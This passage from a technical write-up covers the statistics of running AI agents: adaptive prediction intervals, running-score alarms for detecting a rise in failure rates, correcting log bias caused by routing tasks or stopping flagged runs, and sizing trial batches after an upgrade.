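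The step size is hard to choose. As *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) explains, a small step adapts slowly, and a large one can make the intervals swing between too wide and too narrow. With a step of 0.1, two misses in a row would remove the upper limit. Gibbs and Candès's later method, in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), tunes the step as results arrive. Its guarantee drops three requirements of their 2021 guarantee for short periods: a known amount of change, a particular statistical model of the data, and a forecaster that is never refitted.

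This method is harder to apply to agent runs because outcomes arrive late. If an operator starts 20 runs together, all 20 have the same setting. The operator does learn of a miss on an upper bound early, as soon as the run passes the bound. *TokenCast* fixes its interval correction in advance, so it wouldn't adapt this way. No published study appears to have tested adaptive intervals on agent runs.

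### Detecting an unannounced change

If nobody announces a change, the operator has to detect it from the outcomes. A running score works better for this than judging each failure separately. For an agent that usually fails 20% of the time, the operator could add 2 to the score after each failure, subtract 1 after each success, never let it go below zero, and investigate when it reaches 8. Four failures in a row would trigger an investigation, as would five failures mixed with one or two successes.

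If the failure rate stays at 20%, this rule gives a false alarm about once every 254 runs. The alarm comes after 23 runs on average if the rate rises to 40%, and after about 14 if it rises to 50%. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. These figures assume independent runs, so a server fault that makes five simultaneous runs fail will also set off the alarm.

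A batch of hard tasks will also set off the alarm. To avoid this, the operator can score each outcome against the forecast for that task, so that failing a task with a 70% forecast of failure counts much less toward the alarm than failing one with a 5% forecast. If the alarm still goes off, the agent has probably changed, and the operator should give less weight to runs from before the failures began to accumulate.

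### Forecasts that change their own log

Acting on a forecast affects which outcomes the log will contain. If an operator sends all migrations to a stronger model because an agent is forecast to do badly on them, the log will have no new results for that agent on migrations. The operator then can't tell from the log whether the forecast was wrong or whether an upgrade has since fixed the problem. The agent's overall success rate also looks better, because it now gets only the tasks that suit it.

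Stopping runs causes a similar problem. Suppose a monitor flags 200 of 1,000 runs. If every run were allowed to finish, 50 of the flagged runs and 700 of the other 800 would succeed. If the operator instead stops the flagged runs and records them as failures, every flag looks correct and the agent's success rate appears to be 70% instead of 75%. A new monitor trained on this log will learn to repeat the old one's false alarms.

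The operator can fix this by letting a random sample of the flagged runs finish. If one in ten continues, about 20 runs will finish and about five will succeed. Each stands for ten flagged runs, so the estimated total is 700 + 50 successes, which restores the 75%. The sample also shows that about a quarter of the alarms are false, although with 20 runs the 95% interval is wide, from 9% to 49%. If the operator instead picks the runs that seem most promising, the sample will make the monitor look worse than it is.

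The same method works for routing. The operator can send one task in 20 to the model with the worse forecast, and record the probability of each choice to calculate the weights later. This causes some extra failures, so it makes sense to leave out urgent tasks and those where a failure would do real damage.

### Trial batches after an upgrade

The quickest way to measure the effect of an upgrade is to run the same tasks on the old and new versions, with the same prompts, limits and tests. Any change in results is then due to the upgrade or to chance, not to a different mix of tasks. If both the model and the harness change, testing one change at a time shows which one changed the results.

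The size of the batch determines what it can detect. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use the standard rule that an effect must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80% chance of showing up as statistically significant. For an agent with a success rate of about 80%, the rule gives these results:

| Runs in the batch | Detectable change if the old rate is well known | Detectable change if each version runs the batch once |
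|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 points | 35 points |
| 50 | 16 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 11 points | 16 points |
| 400 | 6 points | 8 points |

Twenty tasks were enough to correct *TokenCast*'s forecasts for a new field of work. They can also reveal a change in cost. If single runs typically differ from their task's median by a factor of 1.3, as Bai and colleagues' token counts suggest, running the old and new versions once on each of 20 tasks can reliably detect a cost increase of about a third, provided the increase is similar on every task. However, 20 tasks would miss most changes in the success rate that matter to an operator.

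Comparing the versions task by task makes better use of the runs. Most tasks have the same outcome with both versions, and only those that switch help show whether the failure rate changed. If 50 tasks produce eight new failures and two new successes, there is an 11% chance of an imbalance that large without any real change. With nine new failures and one new success, the chance is 2%.

Tasks with mixed past results are the most sensitive to small changes, so they should make up most of the batch. A few tasks that the agent has always solved are also worth including, because a failure on one often means that a tool or permission has broken. The batch measures the change between versions, but it doesn't represent the queue, so the operator has to apply that change to the old success rate on ordinary work.
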